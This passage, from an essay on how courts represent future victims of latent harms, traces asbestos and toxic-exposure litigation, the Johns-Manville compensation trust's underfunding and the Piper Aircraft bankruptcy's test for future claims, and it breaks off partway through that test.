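# Legal Representation of Future Victims and Its Lessons for AI Decisions

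## People harmed later and who may speak for them

Lawyers call an injury latent when it appears many years after the conduct that caused it. For example, a factory buries a solvent or a company sells asbestos insulation, and people fall ill decades later, when the factory has closed and the company has spent its money. A future victim is a person who will be harmed by conduct that has already happened or that someone is deciding on now. Since the early 1980s, American courts have tried several ways of letting somebody speak for future victims before their injuries appear, chiefly in bankruptcies and class actions. Israel, Hungary and Wales have at times had officials who speak for future generations while a government is still making a decision.

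A worker might breathe asbestos dust in 1965, feel well in 1985 and fall ill in 1995. In 1965 he has no case to bring to court, because he has no injury and most likely doesn't know the dust is dangerous. Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2002), in *Asbestos Litigation Costs and Compensation*, date the growth of American asbestos suits from 1973, when a federal appeals court held the manufacturers strictly liable to injured workers, who therefore did not have to prove carelessness.

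By 1985 well over 20,000 people had sued. The worker may by now know what he breathed, but he is healthy, and courts were turning healthy people away. Twelve years later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided a case almost exactly like his, *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley, a railroad pipefitter, had worked in asbestos dust for about an hour a day from 1985 to 1988. One of his experts put his added risk of death at 1 to 5 percent and another at 1 to 3 percent, and the railroad admitted negligence. The Court denied him any compensation for his fear of cancer "unless, and until, he manifests symptoms of a disease", and it refused him a lump sum for medical check-ups. The justices worried that judges and juries could not tell serious claims from trivial ones, and that liability would have no predictable limit. State courts disagree about check-ups. *Blessed Are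 The (Global) Peacemakers*, a law review comment, supports a proposal before the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model rules, to let exposed people claim the cost of testing without proof of present injury.

In 1995 the worker finally has an injury that a court will recognize. Whether he gets anything depends on whether the legal deadline passed while he was well and whether the company still has money. Carroll and colleagues counted 16 asbestos bankruptcies in the 1980s, 18 in the 1990s and 22 more between January 2000 and the spring of 2002.

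### Three groups of future victims

The worker of 1985 is an exposed future victim because he has come into contact with the hazard but is still healthy. *Judicial Management of Mass Tort Bankruptcy Cases* (Gibson, 2005), a manual for American judges, distinguishes people like him from people whom the company's product has not yet reached but will later injure. A living person in the second group is a future victim without contact, such as an electrician who has never touched asbestos by 1985 but drills into a ceiling lined with the same company's board in 1990. An unborn future victim, such as a child who will be born in 1991 and go to school under that ceiling, does not yet exist in 1985.

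The groups differ in what anyone can still do for them and in how easily anyone can identify them. No one can remove the fibers from the worker's lungs, so he can hope only for medical care and money, but his employer's payroll records may identify him. A warning or a repair could still prevent any harm to the electrician and the child, but nobody in 1985 can name them, and they have no reason to follow a court case about somebody else's insulation.

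### Getting into court, and getting there in time

Standing is the right to bring a case to court. American federal courts grant it only to people whose injury is present or, in the Supreme Court's word, "imminent". The Center for Progressive Reform, a policy research group, gives the example of rising seas. People who will be harmed in later centuries cannot sue because they do not exist yet, and even someone alive today who may live to 2100 will struggle to show that the injury is imminent.

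Plaintiffs have ways around the rule. In the *Duke Power* case, a citizens' group challenged a federal law that capped what the owners of a nuclear reactor would pay after a major accident. The cap would affect the group's members directly only if an accident happened, which it might never do. The group got into court by identifying an effect that the possible disaster already had on people. This approach helps a neighbor of the reactor, who can point to a present effect, but does little for someone who has no connection yet with the hazard.

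Time limits on lawsuits are a separate difficulty, especially for people whose injuries develop slowly. A statute of limitations normally starts to run when the injury occurs or when the victim discovers it, or should have. A statute of repose starts to run at the defendant's last wrongful act, whether or not anyone has been hurt by then. The North Carolina law in the U.S. Supreme Court case *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014) included both limits. It gave people three years to sue after the damage became apparent or should have, but barred any suit more than ten years after the defendant's last act.

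CTS ran an electronics plant in Asheville, North Carolina, where it stored the solvent trichloroethylene, and sold the land in 1987. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency told people living there that their well water was contaminated. They sued in 2011, within the state's three-year statute of limitations. But its ten-year statute of repose had run out in 1997, twelve years before they knew about the contamination. A federal statute overrides state statutes of limitations that start too early for victims of toxic releases, but the Supreme Court held that it does not override statutes of repose. The expert group whose report led to the federal rule had recommended that states repeal both statutes of repose and limitations periods that start too early.

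The argument for statutes of repose is that they provide certainty. According to the summary in Justia's *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), they reflect a legislature's judgment that a defendant should at some point be free of liability. Whether such a statute can bar a victim's suit depends on where the victim lives. SCOTUSblog's *Court's narrow reading of Superfund's preemption provision leaves victims of toxic exposure* reported that only a handful of states other than North Carolina had such statutes, and Barclay (2015) records that North Carolina has since exempted suits over groundwater.

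European courts have faced the same problem with asbestos itself. Hans Moor's dates are close to the worker's. Swissinfo's *Asbestos victims achieve victory at European court* reports that he inhaled the dust at an engineering factory between 1965 and 1978, learned in 2004 that he had cancer, and died the next year. Swiss law allowed ten years from the breach of duty to bring a claim, so his time ran out in 1988, sixteen years before his diagnosis. For a worker exposed only in 1965, it would have run out in 1975.

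The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Moor's family in 2014. It held that where science shows that a person could not have known they had the disease, national courts must take this into account in calculating the time limit for suing. Swiss courts let the family's claim go ahead in 2015, according to the Council of Europe's *Howald Moor and Others v. Switzerland*. The European Court ruled again in *Jann-Zwicker and Jann v. Switzerland* (2024), about a man who had played as a child beside an asbestos factory, moved away in 1972 and fell ill 32 years later. Swissinfo's *Top Swiss court approves appeal against asbestos ruling* reports that a cantonal court must now re-examine that case.

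These rulings are narrow. Widmer Lüchinger (2025), in *Forever Chemicals and Tort Law*, points out that the judges left in place time limits that run from the defendant's act, and asked only that courts allow for what nobody could have known. In 2020 Switzerland lengthened its limit for personal injury to 20 years, which Moor and Jann would both still have missed. Widmer Lüchinger also doubts that the rulings cover victims who fall ill within the time limit but cannot yet prove the cause. People exposed to PFAS, the long-lasting industrial compounds known as forever chemicals, are usually in this position, because PFAS have no signature disease like mesothelioma, the cancer linked to asbestos.

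One way to deal with filing deadlines is to let people sue before they are ill. In December 2023 the Swedish Supreme Court held that high levels of PFAS in the blood of people who had drunk contaminated water counted as bodily harm, even without symptoms. It noted the danger that their claims would otherwise expire. Some American courts had earlier allowed claims for increased risk where the exposed person had a symptomless physical change, partly because of a rule that a victim must claim all the damage from one wrong in a single suit. But Widmer Lüchinger expects that compensation for a risk would fall well short of the loss from the disease, and a person who accepts it may be unable to claim more if the disease develops.

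### Why companies want to settle claims that do not exist yet

A company that cannot pay its debts can ask an American bankruptcy court for a reorganization. The filing halts the lawsuits against it. The company then negotiates with its creditors over a plan that sets who receives what. Creditors vote on the plan in groups, and if the judge confirms it, it binds everyone, including those who voted no. If the talks fail, the alternative is liquidation, in which the company's assets are sold and the proceeds divided.

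A company facing claims for latent injuries may still be paying its bills when it files for bankruptcy. Tung's *The Future Claims Representative in Mass Tort Bankruptcy* describes the decline it fears. The company has sold a product for decades, illness may take as long as forty years to appear, and no one can tell lenders how large the total liability will be. Credit becomes scarce, suppliers and customers leave, and the business slowly fails. A plan that pays only people who are already sick doesn't remove this threat, so the company also wants the plan to cover people who will become sick later.

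Courts worked out a way to include future victims in a company's bankruptcy. The judge appoints a future claims representative, who bargains on their behalf, and experts estimate the total value of future claims. The bankruptcy plan then funds a compensation trust that pays people as they fall ill. The judge also issues a channeling injunction, which sends all claims to the trust and bars suits against the company. In 1994, Congress wrote this procedure into law, but only for asbestos cases. Gibson counted more than seventy companies that had entered bankruptcy by 2005 mainly to get rid of mass injury claims.

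A class action achieves a similar result in a different way. A few people sue on behalf of many, and the result binds every class member who does not opt out, which means leaving the class and keeping the right to sue alone. The pressure to include future claims comes mostly at settlement, because a defendant that pays everyone who is sick in 1985 gains little if everyone who was healthy then can sue in 1995. *Back to the Futures* (2000), a law review article, reports that defendants and their insurers refuse any deal on latent injuries that leaves out future claims, and that plaintiffs' lawyers are quite willing to include them. Defense lawyers call the goal "global peace". The same lawyers may then be negotiating for sick people who want cash now and healthy people who need the money to be there later.

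### Whether to settle early

The case against settling early is that the worker loses his right to sue before he knows he has one, in exchange for a claim on a fund whose size depends on a forecast. Notice hardly helps, because a newspaper advertisement about a bankruptcy means nothing to a man who feels well and may not know he breathed asbestos. The Supreme Court has doubted that adequate notice to such people is possible. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, argued in a brief about Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, that people cannot protect what they do not know they stand to lose.

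The case for settling is that a future victim's right to sue may be worthless by the time he can use it. Tung argues that without a settlement, the company will probably fail eventually, and the last people to fall ill will have nobody to sue. The early years of asbestos litigation support his point about who gets paid first. Carroll and colleagues found that $54 billion had been spent on the litigation, with more than half going to lawyers and other legal costs. About 65 percent of the compensation had gone to people without cancer, most of whom could still live their daily lives as before. A worker who develops mesothelioma in 1995 would be paid only after all of them.

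Wasserman (2014), in *Future Claimants and the Quest for Global Peace*, proposes a way to avoid the choice. The class action would settle only the claims of people who are already ill. The company would then offer comparable terms to others as they fell ill, adjusted for inflation, medical advances and changes in the law, and anyone could refuse and sue. This looks better for the worker than a settlement that binds him, provided the company is still solvent in 1995. If the company is going under, an offer due in ten years is worth little. A lot therefore depends on whether the company would really have failed without the binding settlement. The company has the best information on that, but it also wants the settlement.

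### What a representative needs

A representative can help future victims only with a right to be heard, information about how many victims there will be, loyalty to them alone, and money that lasts. American bankruptcies have fallen short on each of these.

Future victims cannot ask for a representative, so whether they are heard has depended on people with other interests. Usually the company makes the request, because it needs a representative in order to bind future victims to the plan. When the asbestos company H.K. Porter was liquidating and had no business to protect, the company and its creditors opposed an appointment. The court at first refused to make one, but later did so on its own initiative. In the bankruptcy of Dow Corning, a maker of breast implants, the public interest lawyer Alan Morrison applied to represent women whose implants had not yet harmed them. The judge refused,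 reasoning that the women knew they had implants and could speak for themselves. Even an appointed representative may have a limited role. In the bankruptcy of UNR, another asbestos case, the representative could speak about the reorganization plan but needed the judge's permission to join any other dispute. Gibson found that representatives had not voted on plans on future victims' behalf either. They had leverage because other parties feared that a plan the representatives opposed would lack legitimacy.

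Forecasts of future claims have a poor record. In 1982 some 21,000 people had claimed for asbestos injuries, and respected analysts thought future costs might reach $38 billion. By the end of 2000 more than 600,000 had claimed, and Carroll and colleagues reported estimates of a final cost between $200 billion and $265 billion. At most half of the eventual claimants had come forward by then, and perhaps only a fifth. Estimates also varied widely when A.H. Robins went bankrupt over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured its users. Five experts valued the claims at anything from $800 million to $7 billion. Whoever chooses the estimate decides how much of the company future victims can ask for, and a low estimate benefits all the other parties to the negotiation.

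Future victims cannot hire, watch or dismiss their lawyer, so it is hard to ensure the lawyer's loyalty. Tung calls the representative an agent without a principal. The judge chooses the representative and controls her fees, and a judge's reputation benefits when a company is rescued. The other lawyers meet again in the next large case and have their own reasons to value a representative who goes along. In the Robins bankruptcy, the judge picked Stanley Joynes, a young lawyer with apparently no significant bankruptcy experience, and refused him a Harvard expert who would probably have charged less than $50,000 in total.

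Yet Joynes won a change in the plan so that future victims who had missed the filing deadline could still be paid, and Tung himself cites a judgment that Joynes served them "admirably". Gibson adds that a loyal representative may sincerely prefer a rescue to a liquidation. She advises judges to appoint nobody who also represents present claimants, to look at what a candidate won for future victims in earlier cases, and to pay for the representative's own lawyers and financial experts.

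A trust has to keep enough money for people whose illness takes decades to appear. If it pays generously at first, it may have nothing left for those who fall ill in its thirtieth year, but holding back too much underpays people who are dying now. The rules for leftover money also matter. One proposal in the Robins case would have returned it to the company, which would have given Robins a reason to want every payment small.

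### Before the decision or after the harm

All of these representatives become involved after the harmful conduct, when only the money is left to divide. Others try to change a decision before it is final. Parliamentary commissioners for future generations do this, and so would the UN Special Envoy for Future Generations that the Secretary-General proposed. Wilson and Ware (2024) support that proposal in *Ensuring UN Resilience Through a Special Envoy for Future Generations*. Lawsuits brought for people not yet born often aim to change a government's decision too. *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance* links judges' growing openness to such suits to climate change, and examines whether the suits can correct the habit of considering only the present when making decisions.

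A representative who arrives after the decision has a known product, a defendant and a sum to negotiate over, and the other side needs the representative's consent enough to pay something for it. A commissioner who speaks before the decision has no such leverage and may be arguing about harm that never happens. But only someone speaking in 1965 or earlier could have prevented the worker's exposure to the dust. By 1985, the most that anyone could win for him was a medical check-up and a place in the queue for compensation.

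## The Johns-Manville bankruptcy and the trust that ran short

If the worker of 1965 had breathed Johns-Manville's asbestos dust, he would have waited for compensation from the Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust, the first compensation trust for asbestos victims. The trust exists because Johns-Manville, once the largest American producer of asbestos, filed for reorganization in August 1982 while it was still solvent. According to the U.S. District Court's *In Re Joint Eastern & Southern Dist. Asbestos Lit* (1991), which reviewed the bankruptcy, the company had assets of $2.25 billion and a net worth of $830 million. It faced more than 17,000 pending lawsuits. It had already settled or fought about 3,570 claims, at an average cost of $20,000 each. At that rate, the pending suits would have cost about $340 million, which the company could probably have raised.

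The directors were worried about suits that nobody had brought yet. Consultants had forecast about 45,000 suits from 1982 on, with a fairly firm minimum of 30,000 and a maximum of 120,000. A company officer assumed a cost of $40,000 per case, twice the earlier average, and concluded that the total over twenty years could be $2 billion or many times that. Insurers were also refusing to pay on policies worth at least $600 million. Burton Lifland, the bankruptcy judge, accepted in *In Re Johns-Manville Corp* (Lifland, 1984) that the otherwise "economically robust" company would not have filed if it weren't for future victims. Lawyers for people who were already ill asked him to dismiss the case as an attempt to avoid paying full compensation, but it went ahead.

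### A lawyer for people who were still healthy

Keene Corp., another asbestos company that many of the same people were suing, asked the court to have someone represent future victims. Keene presumably feared that victims whom Manville did not pay would seek money from the other defendants. Lifland agreed to the request in January 1984, reasoning that if a plan ignored people who would fall ill later, Manville might have to file for bankruptcy repeatedly, with less left each time for later victims. The existing committee of asbestos victims could not speak for these people because it represented those who had already sued.

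Lifland's definition covered only people who had come into contact with Manville's asbestos by the day of the filing. It left out anyone first exposed afterward, like the electrician who drills into the ceiling in 1990. The main issue in the later Piper Aircraft case was whether such people have a claim at all.

In August 1984 Lifland appointed Leon Silverman, a New York lawyer, as legal representative of the future claimants. Silverman could investigate the company, help draft the plan and ask the court to put a trustee in charge, and the company's estate paid him. The committee of people already ill appealed, along with a shareholders' committee and Peter John Robinson, an exposed future victim. By the time of the hearing, they objected mainly to Silverman having the powers of a creditors' committee, rather than to the appointment itself. Those powers might imply that future victims were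 creditors, whose rights a bankruptcy can wipe out. Leval (1985), in *In Re Johns-Manville Corp*, upheld the appointment and found no such implication, and the parties defending the appointment promised not to argue that there was one.

The plan that emerged the next year still took away future victims' right to sue the company.

### The plan and its money

Manville proposed the plan in August 1986, after four years of negotiation. People with asbestos claims voted overwhelmingly for it, and the common shareholders were the only group to reject it. The shareholders had the most to lose, because the trust could end up owning most of the company.

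According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *Matter of Johns-Manville Corp* (1986), the trust would start with $815 million in cash, receivables and insurance money. Manville would pay it $75 million a year for 24 years, starting in the trust's third year. The trust would also own or have access to up to 80 percent of the company's common stock, and from the fourth year it could draw up to 20 percent of the company's profits for as long as asbestos claims continued. In return, a channeling injunction protected Manville from suits over its asbestos.

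Lawrence Kane, who led a group of several hundred people already ill, appealed, arguing among other things that the plan discharged the rights of future victims. In *Kane v. Johns-Manville* (1988), the appeals court held that he lacked standing to argue for them. The trust opened on November 28, 1988. Manville had paid no asbestos claims in the six years since filing for bankruptcy.

### How far the forecasts missed

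The trust was supposed to "satisfy in full" the claims of present and future victims, as the Second Circuit recalled in *Findley v. Blinken*, a later appeal in the same litigation. Whether it could do that depended on how many people would claim, when, and for how much.

Manville had first expected 35,000 claims beyond those already pending, but more than 50,000 arrived during the bankruptcy. When the court confirmed the plan in December 1986, the company was forecasting 83,000 to 100,000 claims, at $25,000 each in 1986, rising four percent a year. Kane's group disputed these numbers, but Lifland found them reasonable. He added that an exact count was "not imperative" because the trust would keep receiving its share of the company's profits until it had paid the last victim.

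That was a mistake about timing as much as about totals. At $25,000 a claim, $75 million a year pays 3,000 people. The trust had received 60,000 claims by March 1989 and 143,000 by March 1990, an increase of 83,000 in one year. By February 1991 it had received over 170,000. The average claim was also higher than planned, at $42,128 instead of the roughly $30,400 that four percent growth would have produced by then.

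Lederer (2005) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the trust had received more than 690,000 claims by September of that year, about seven times the high end of the 1986 forecast. According to *Johns Manville & Asbestos* by Motley Rice, a law firm whose members advise the trust, more than one million people had been paid by 2026.

Later forecasts used better data but were little more accurate. In 1990 the trust expected 47,000 further claims. The highest estimate from Mark Peterson, an analyst advising the judges, was 366,000 claims in total, about half the number received by 2005. In *In Re Joint East. & South. Dist. Asbestos Litig*, Weinstein and Lifland (2002) quoted a lawyer for the claimants who said that the projections had always been "wrong in one direction".

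One reason is that forecasts of disease don't predict claims well. Doctors can estimate how many insulation workers will get mesothelioma, but the number of people with mildly scarred lungs who will file claims depends on lawyers, unions and what other people have been paid. By 2002 a large and growing share of the claims came from people without cancer. The judges in 1991 also thought it mattered that the company had made the early forecasts itself. They appointed Margaret Berger, a law professor, to find neutral experts. She met considerable opposition from the claimants' lawyers and had trouble finding an epidemiologist who knew asbestos well and whom neither side would consider partisan.

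### The money runs out

The trust had to take claims in the order they were filed, because the claimants' lawyers had insisted on it. Its staff often settled claims in bulk. In June 1988, before the trust had formally opened, the staff met with one law firm and settled 835 claims in an afternoon. The trust offered $20.9 million and agreed to $31.5 million.

Claims from before the bankruptcy eventually took about $625 million of the trust's initial $837 million in cash. Many of those claimants had already received roughly full compensation from other asbestos companies. In the same month, a staff member reminded a lawyer that the trust expected another 150,000 claims, 50% more than the plan's maximum.

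By January 1989 the trust was publicly warning lawyers of delays, which gave them a reason to hurry. A claimant with a trial date could move ahead in the queue, and the other asbestos companies won the right to bring the trust into their own cases from July 1989. In 1990 the trust spent about $50 million on outside lawyers. That April it announced that it would pay 40 percent of each claim when the claim's turn came and the rest five years later. Someone who filed in 1990 would have received the first payment in 2015 and the rest in 2020.

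The new schedule made a courtroom judgment even more attractive, because it might be enforceable at once. In July 1990 the judges stopped all payments. Marvin Frankel, a former judge whom they had asked to examine the accounts, valued the trust's assets at $2.1 billion to $2.7 billion and its debts at nearly $7 billion, including the 47,000 future claims the trust then expected. He called the trust "deeply insolvent". On those figures, which were too optimistic, it could pay between 30 and 39 cents on the dollar.

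### From full payment to five percent

Fixing the trust took more than four years. In September 1990 Manville agreed to provide up to $520 million over seven years if the trust changed how it paid claimants. In 1991 the judges approved a settlement as a class action that nobody could opt out of. An appeals court accepted the ban on opting out but sent the case back in 1992 because the class had no subclasses. The judges then created six, with separate ones for present and future claimants, and the parties negotiated again. The judges approved the new settlement in January 1995.

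Under the new rules, the trust paid every claimant the same share of their claim's agreed value, known as the payment percentage. The rules set a value for each of seven disease categories, so most people no longer had to sue to establish what their claim was worth. The trust had to review the percentage periodically against its assets and expected claims.

The payment percentage, the share of a claim's value that the trust pays, began at 10 percent. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the trust hoped to raise it after learning more about future filings. Instead, in June 2001 the trust cut it to 5 percent for claims filed since about October 2000. The trust was paying 7.5 percent by the end of 2008 and still was four years later, according to Scarcella and Kelso's *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts* (2013). At that rate, a mesothelioma victim whose claim the trust valued at $350,000 received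 $26,250, according to a table published by the Pennsylvania General Assembly (2013). A law firm's guide, *What Is an Asbestos Bankruptcy Trust Fund?*, gives the 2026 figure as 5.1 percent, which would be $17,850 on the same claim. Most claims are worth far less. In 2024, by Motley Rice's count, the trust settled 13,572 claims for about $49.5 million, an average of about $3,650.

The company did better than the trust. Berkshire Hathaway bought it in 2001, and its annual sales now exceed $8 billion. The trust benefited from the company's recovery early on, when it held the company's stock and bonds, but a victim who falls ill today has no claim on the company beyond what the trust has left.

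### The statute Congress built on the case

Lifland had based the injunction on general language in bankruptcy law, and nobody could be sure that it would hold against people who fell ill decades later. Section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code, added in 1994 for asbestos cases, allows a court to issue an injunction that binds future victims. The court must find that the company will probably face substantial future claims, that nobody can determine their number, amount or timing, and that letting people pursue them outside the trust would threaten fair treatment of everyone. Several other conditions also apply.

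The court must appoint a legal representative to protect people who may file claims later. If the injunction also shields others, such as the company's insurers, the court must find that this is fair to those future claimants, given what the insurers pay in. The statute does not say how to choose the representative, a gap that later led to litigation in the Imerys Talc bankruptcy.

At least 75 percent of the present claimants who vote must approve the plan. Ordinary creditors can approve a plan with more than half of those voting, provided they hold two thirds of the money owed. The higher threshold gives present claimants considerable power over the company, which benefits future victims when claimants use it to get more money into the trust. But it doesn't help future victims when that money is divided. *Voting Rights and the Asbestos Bankruptcy Paradox*, a 2008 article in a Columbia law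 journal, examines whether present claimants are legitimate proxies for future ones and how to remove the representative's own conflicts of interest.

The company must fund the trust at least partly with its own securities and with an obligation to make future payments. The trust must also own a majority of the voting shares of the company, its parent or a bankrupt subsidiary, or have the right to take that majority if specified events occur. This copies Manville's arrangement, in which victims would share in the company's recovery. Scarcella and Kelso found that trusts sell most of their shares after the bankruptcy ends, so the victims' stake in the recovery is often short-lived.

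The condition that most directly addresses the events of 1990 requires the trust to operate in a way that gives "reasonable assurance" that it will value and pay similar present and future claims in substantially the same manner. The statute suggests methods, such as paying equal percentages and regularly reviewing the estimates. But the court judges that assurance when it approves the plan, using the forecasts available then. If those forecasts turn out wrong, the statute does not require earlier claimants to return any of their payments.

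### Other trusts

Companies used the new procedure heavily after 2000. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2011 that there were 60 asbestos trusts, which had paid about 3.3 million claims worth $17.5 billion between 1988 and 2010. Scarcella and Kelso, consultants who work for defendants and insurers, counted another $3.3 billion in payments in 2011 and 2012 and put the trusts' remaining assets at $18.7 billion. Current figures come mostly from firms looking for clients. Mesothelioma Hope's *Mesothelioma and Asbestos Trust Funds* lists over 60 trusts active in 2025, with payment percentages from 1 to 100.

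Scarcella and Kelso list 27 trusts that changed their percentage after 2008 or, like Manville's, had changed it before. Between the first year-end figure in their list and the end of 2012, the percentage fell at 21 of them, rose at five and stayed the same at Manville's. The average across all trusts, weighted by what each pays out, fell by 30 percent.

| Trust | End of 2008 | End of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
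| Owens Corning | 40% | 8.8% |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 34% | 7.5% |
| U.S. Gypsum | 45% | 20% |
| Lummus | 100% | 10% |
| Manville | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A-Best | 3.6% | 17.4% |
| J.T. Thorpe Company Successor | 38% | 57% |

A trust's payment percentage can mislead on its own, because the trust may change the value it assigns to claims at the same time. The DII trust, which Halliburton's bankrupt subsidiaries left behind, cut its percentage from 100 to 52.5 but raised its claim values enough that a mesothelioma victim received more. Total payments in dollars avoid this problem, but they fell too. A mesothelioma victim who qualified for all eight payments offered by six large trusts would have received $437,000 at the end of 2008 and $265,000 four years later. Owens Corning's part of that total fell from $108,000 to $24,000.

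### Whether the trusts favor people who claim early

An invented example, which ignores interest, shows how underestimating claims can hurt later claimants. A trust has $1,000 million and expects 50,000 claims of $20,000 each, which would use up the money exactly. Instead, 150,000 claims arrive, worth $3,000 million. If the trust pays the first 30,000 people in full, it spends $600 million, leaving $400 million for the other 120,000. Each of them gets $3,333, or 16.7 percent of their claim. If the trust had paid everyone the same share from the start, each person would have received $6,667, or 33.3 percent.

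Manville's first two years followed the first pattern. Payment percentages were meant to fix the problem, but critics argue that they only reduce the advantage of claiming early. Scarcella and Kelso point out that when a trust raises its percentage, many trusts pay the difference to people they have already paid, and when a trust lowers it, earlier claimants keep what they have. So only people who wait risk losing money. Scarcella and Kelso's clients have an interest in making the trusts look bad, but law firms on the other side tell victims much the same thing. *What Is an Asbestos Bankruptcy Trust Fund?* advises readers that people who file sooner tend to get higher percentages. Future victims can't file early because they aren't ill yet.

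The trusts' defenders can reply that the percentages are revisable and that some have gone up. At the trust left by Celotex, another asbestos company, the trustees cut the percentage from 9.4 to 6.5 in the Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust's *Payment Percentage Adjustment* (2013) and raised it to 7.7 in the *Payment Percentage Adjustment* of 2015. It later reached 8 percent, and the *Notice of Payment Percentage and DCP Adjustments* (2023) lowered it to 7. Each time the trustees consulted the representative of future claimants, who keeps the job after the bankruptcy ends. Manville's representative retired after 29 years, as Lexis Legal News reported in *Johns-Manville Trust, Trustees Suggest Replacement For Representative Who Resigned*. More recently, *Three Asbestos Trusts Bump Up Payment Percentages* reported increases at three trusts, including National Gypsum's, which went from 40 to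 45 percent but had paid 55.6 percent until 2010.

The reply works only when the trust sets its first percentage too low. Suppose the trust in the example starts at 25 percent. The first 30,000 people get $5,000 each, and when the true number of claims becomes clear, the trust sends each of them another $1,667 and pays everyone else $6,667, so all 150,000 get the same amount. If it starts at 50 percent, the first 30,000 keep $10,000 each and the rest get $5,833, and a later revision can't undo the difference. Most of the errors so far have been percentages set too high.

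This is an argument for starting low, and it is stronger because money held back for later victims earns interest. Austern (2002), testifying to the Senate for the Manville trust, said that it had received $2.05 billion in 1988, had paid out over $2.9 billion and still had about $1.8 billion. But some of the people who are ill when a trust opens will die before any second payment arrives. It is also hard to know what counts as low. Manville's 10 percent rate in 1995 took account of two independent sets of projections running to 2049, and the trust had to halve it six years later.

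## Piper Aircraft: future victims with no claim to represent

Everyone Leon Silverman represented in the Manville bankruptcy had already breathed the company's asbestos. When Piper Aircraft's bankruptcy began on July 1, 1991, most of the people it would injure after the bankruptcy had no connection with the company. Piper had built about 135,000 light aircraft since 1937, and 50,000 to 60,000 of them were still flying in the United States. In *In Re Piper Aircraft Corp* (1994), Judge Robert Mark accepted that some of these planes would crash after the case ended, killing people, and that defects might explain some of the crashes. He had to decide whether the future victims already had a stake in the bankruptcy.

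### Why a buyer wanted crash victims represented

Piper planned to pay its creditors by selling the business or finding investors, but liability for its old planes deterred buyers. AOPA's *Long live The New Piper*, an article from an American pilots' association, reports that an earlier owner had offers of as much as $50 million but turned them down because the bidders would not take on all the liability for the fleet. In 1987 that owner sold Piper for a reported $1 million to $2 million to an entrepreneur who accepted all of it. From that year on Piper had no product liability insurance, so it would have to pay later crash victims out of its own money. When it filed for bankruptcy, it had 45 employees and less than $1,000 in the bank.

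Buyers worried about successor liability. A firm that buys another's assets normally does not take on the seller's debts, but some states let people injured by the seller's products sue the buyer. In April 1993 Pilatus, a Swiss aircraft maker, signed a letter of intent to buy Piper on the condition that Piper ask the court for a representative of future victims. The representative would arrange for part of the sale money to be set aside for them. Pilatus hoped that the bankruptcy could then discharge, or cancel, their claims so that nobody could bring them against the new owner.

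In May 1993 Mark appointed David Epstein to represent all persons, "known or unknown, born or unborn", who might bring claims over events after the court confirmed Piper's plan. The claims had to arise from planes or parts that Piper had made, sold, designed, distributed or supported before confirmation. The group could include an owner, a passenger, a farmer whose barn a plane hit, and a child born in 2000. Mark's order left open whether any of them had a claim that a bankruptcy court could recognize.

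### A claim for $100 million

In July 1993 Epstein filed a claim for about $100 million, based on statistical assumptions about how many people would suffer injury or damage after confirmation because of planes Piper had already built. *Protecting Future Product Liability Claimants* (1999) explains how such a calculation works. Its authors advised the representative of future crash victims in the bankruptcy of an unnamed aircraft maker, almost certainly Piper. Actuaries estimated the number of future lawsuits, the likely payments and the cost of defending every suit, including those the company would win. They then calculated how much money the company would need upfront to cover it all.

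For example, suppose payments and legal costs will be $10 million next year and will fall by 5 percent a year as old planes leave service. If the fund earns 5 percent interest a year, it needs $100 million today, which is $10 million divided by the sum of the two rates, 0.10.

Forecasts of this kind have a better basis than Manville's did. From 1982 to 1994, American private and light aviation had between 433 and 591 fatal accidents a year. An actuary could estimate with some confidence how many people would die in Piper planes, though not who they would be.

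The creditors' committee objected to the claim. Flight International later reported that creditors received $7 million in cash, or 35 cents on the dollar, which implies debts of about $20 million. If Epstein's clients had shared that money in proportion to their claims, their $100 million in claims would have taken five-sixths of it. Piper, which had asked for Epstein's appointment, joined the objection because it now thought it could attract buyers without providing for future victims.

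### Three tests for when a claim exists

Only people with claims can vote on a bankruptcy plan and share in the payments. The Bankruptcy Code defines a claim as a right to payment, even one that is contingent, unmatured or disputed, and Congress called this the "broadest possible definition" in its report on the bill. But Resnick notes in *Bankruptcy as a Vehicle for Resolving Enterprise-Threatening Mass Tort Liability* that Congress did not have mass injuries with future victims in mind when it wrote the Code in 1978. Courts had to work out when such a claim begins, and they reached different answers.

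Under the accrual test, a claim exists once state law would let the person sue, which usually means after the injury. A federal appeals court used this test in *Frenville* (1984), but most other courts rejected it because Congress had meant claims to include obligations that nobody could yet enforce.

Under the conduct test, a claim exists as soon as the company does what makes it liable. A woman named Grady received a Dalkon Shield before its maker, A.H. Robins, filed for bankruptcy, and she discovered her injuries afterward. The appeals court held that she already had a claim when Robins filed, so she could not sue outside the bankruptcy.

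The relationship test requires both conduct by the company and some connection between the company and the victim before a cutoff date. In *Pettibone*, an employer bought a forklift after the manufacturer had filed for bankruptcy, and the forklift later injured its operator. The operator had no connection with the manufacturer before the filing, so he had no claim in the bankruptcy and could still sue.

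The federal appeals court in New York explained the problem with a pure conduct test in an example that Mark quoted. A bankrupt company has built 10,000 bridges and expects one to fail and kill ten people. If conduct alone creates a claim, ten people have claims today, but "there is no way to identify them". Mark wrote that this hypothetical had become reality in Piper's case.

### The ruling against Epstein

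Mark rejected the claim in 1993, and a district judge agreed. Epstein appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and argued for the conduct test. He said Piper had already designed, built and sold the planes, and although the crashes had not yet happened, the Code covers contingent claims. He also argued that requiring claimants to be identifiable would make words like "contingent" and "unmatured" meaningless.

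Black's (1995) opinion for the appeals court in *Epstein v. Official Committee of Unsecured Creditors* starts from the rule that only people with claims take part, and it dismisses the accrual test as too narrow. It then rejects Epstein's version of the conduct test because that version would give a claim to anyone who might one day be exposed to a Piper aircraft. The earlier decisions that looked to a company's conduct did not help him, since they all involved people who had already used a Dalkon Shield or been exposed to asbestos.

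The court adopted the relationship test with one change. Mark had required a connection before the bankruptcy filing, and the appeals court moved the cutoff to the plan's confirmation, since people who come into contact with the product during the case can also be identified. Under the resulting "Piper test", a person has a claim against a manufacturer if two conditions hold:

1. Events before confirmation created a relationship between the person and the product, such as contact, exposure, impact or privity (a direct contract).
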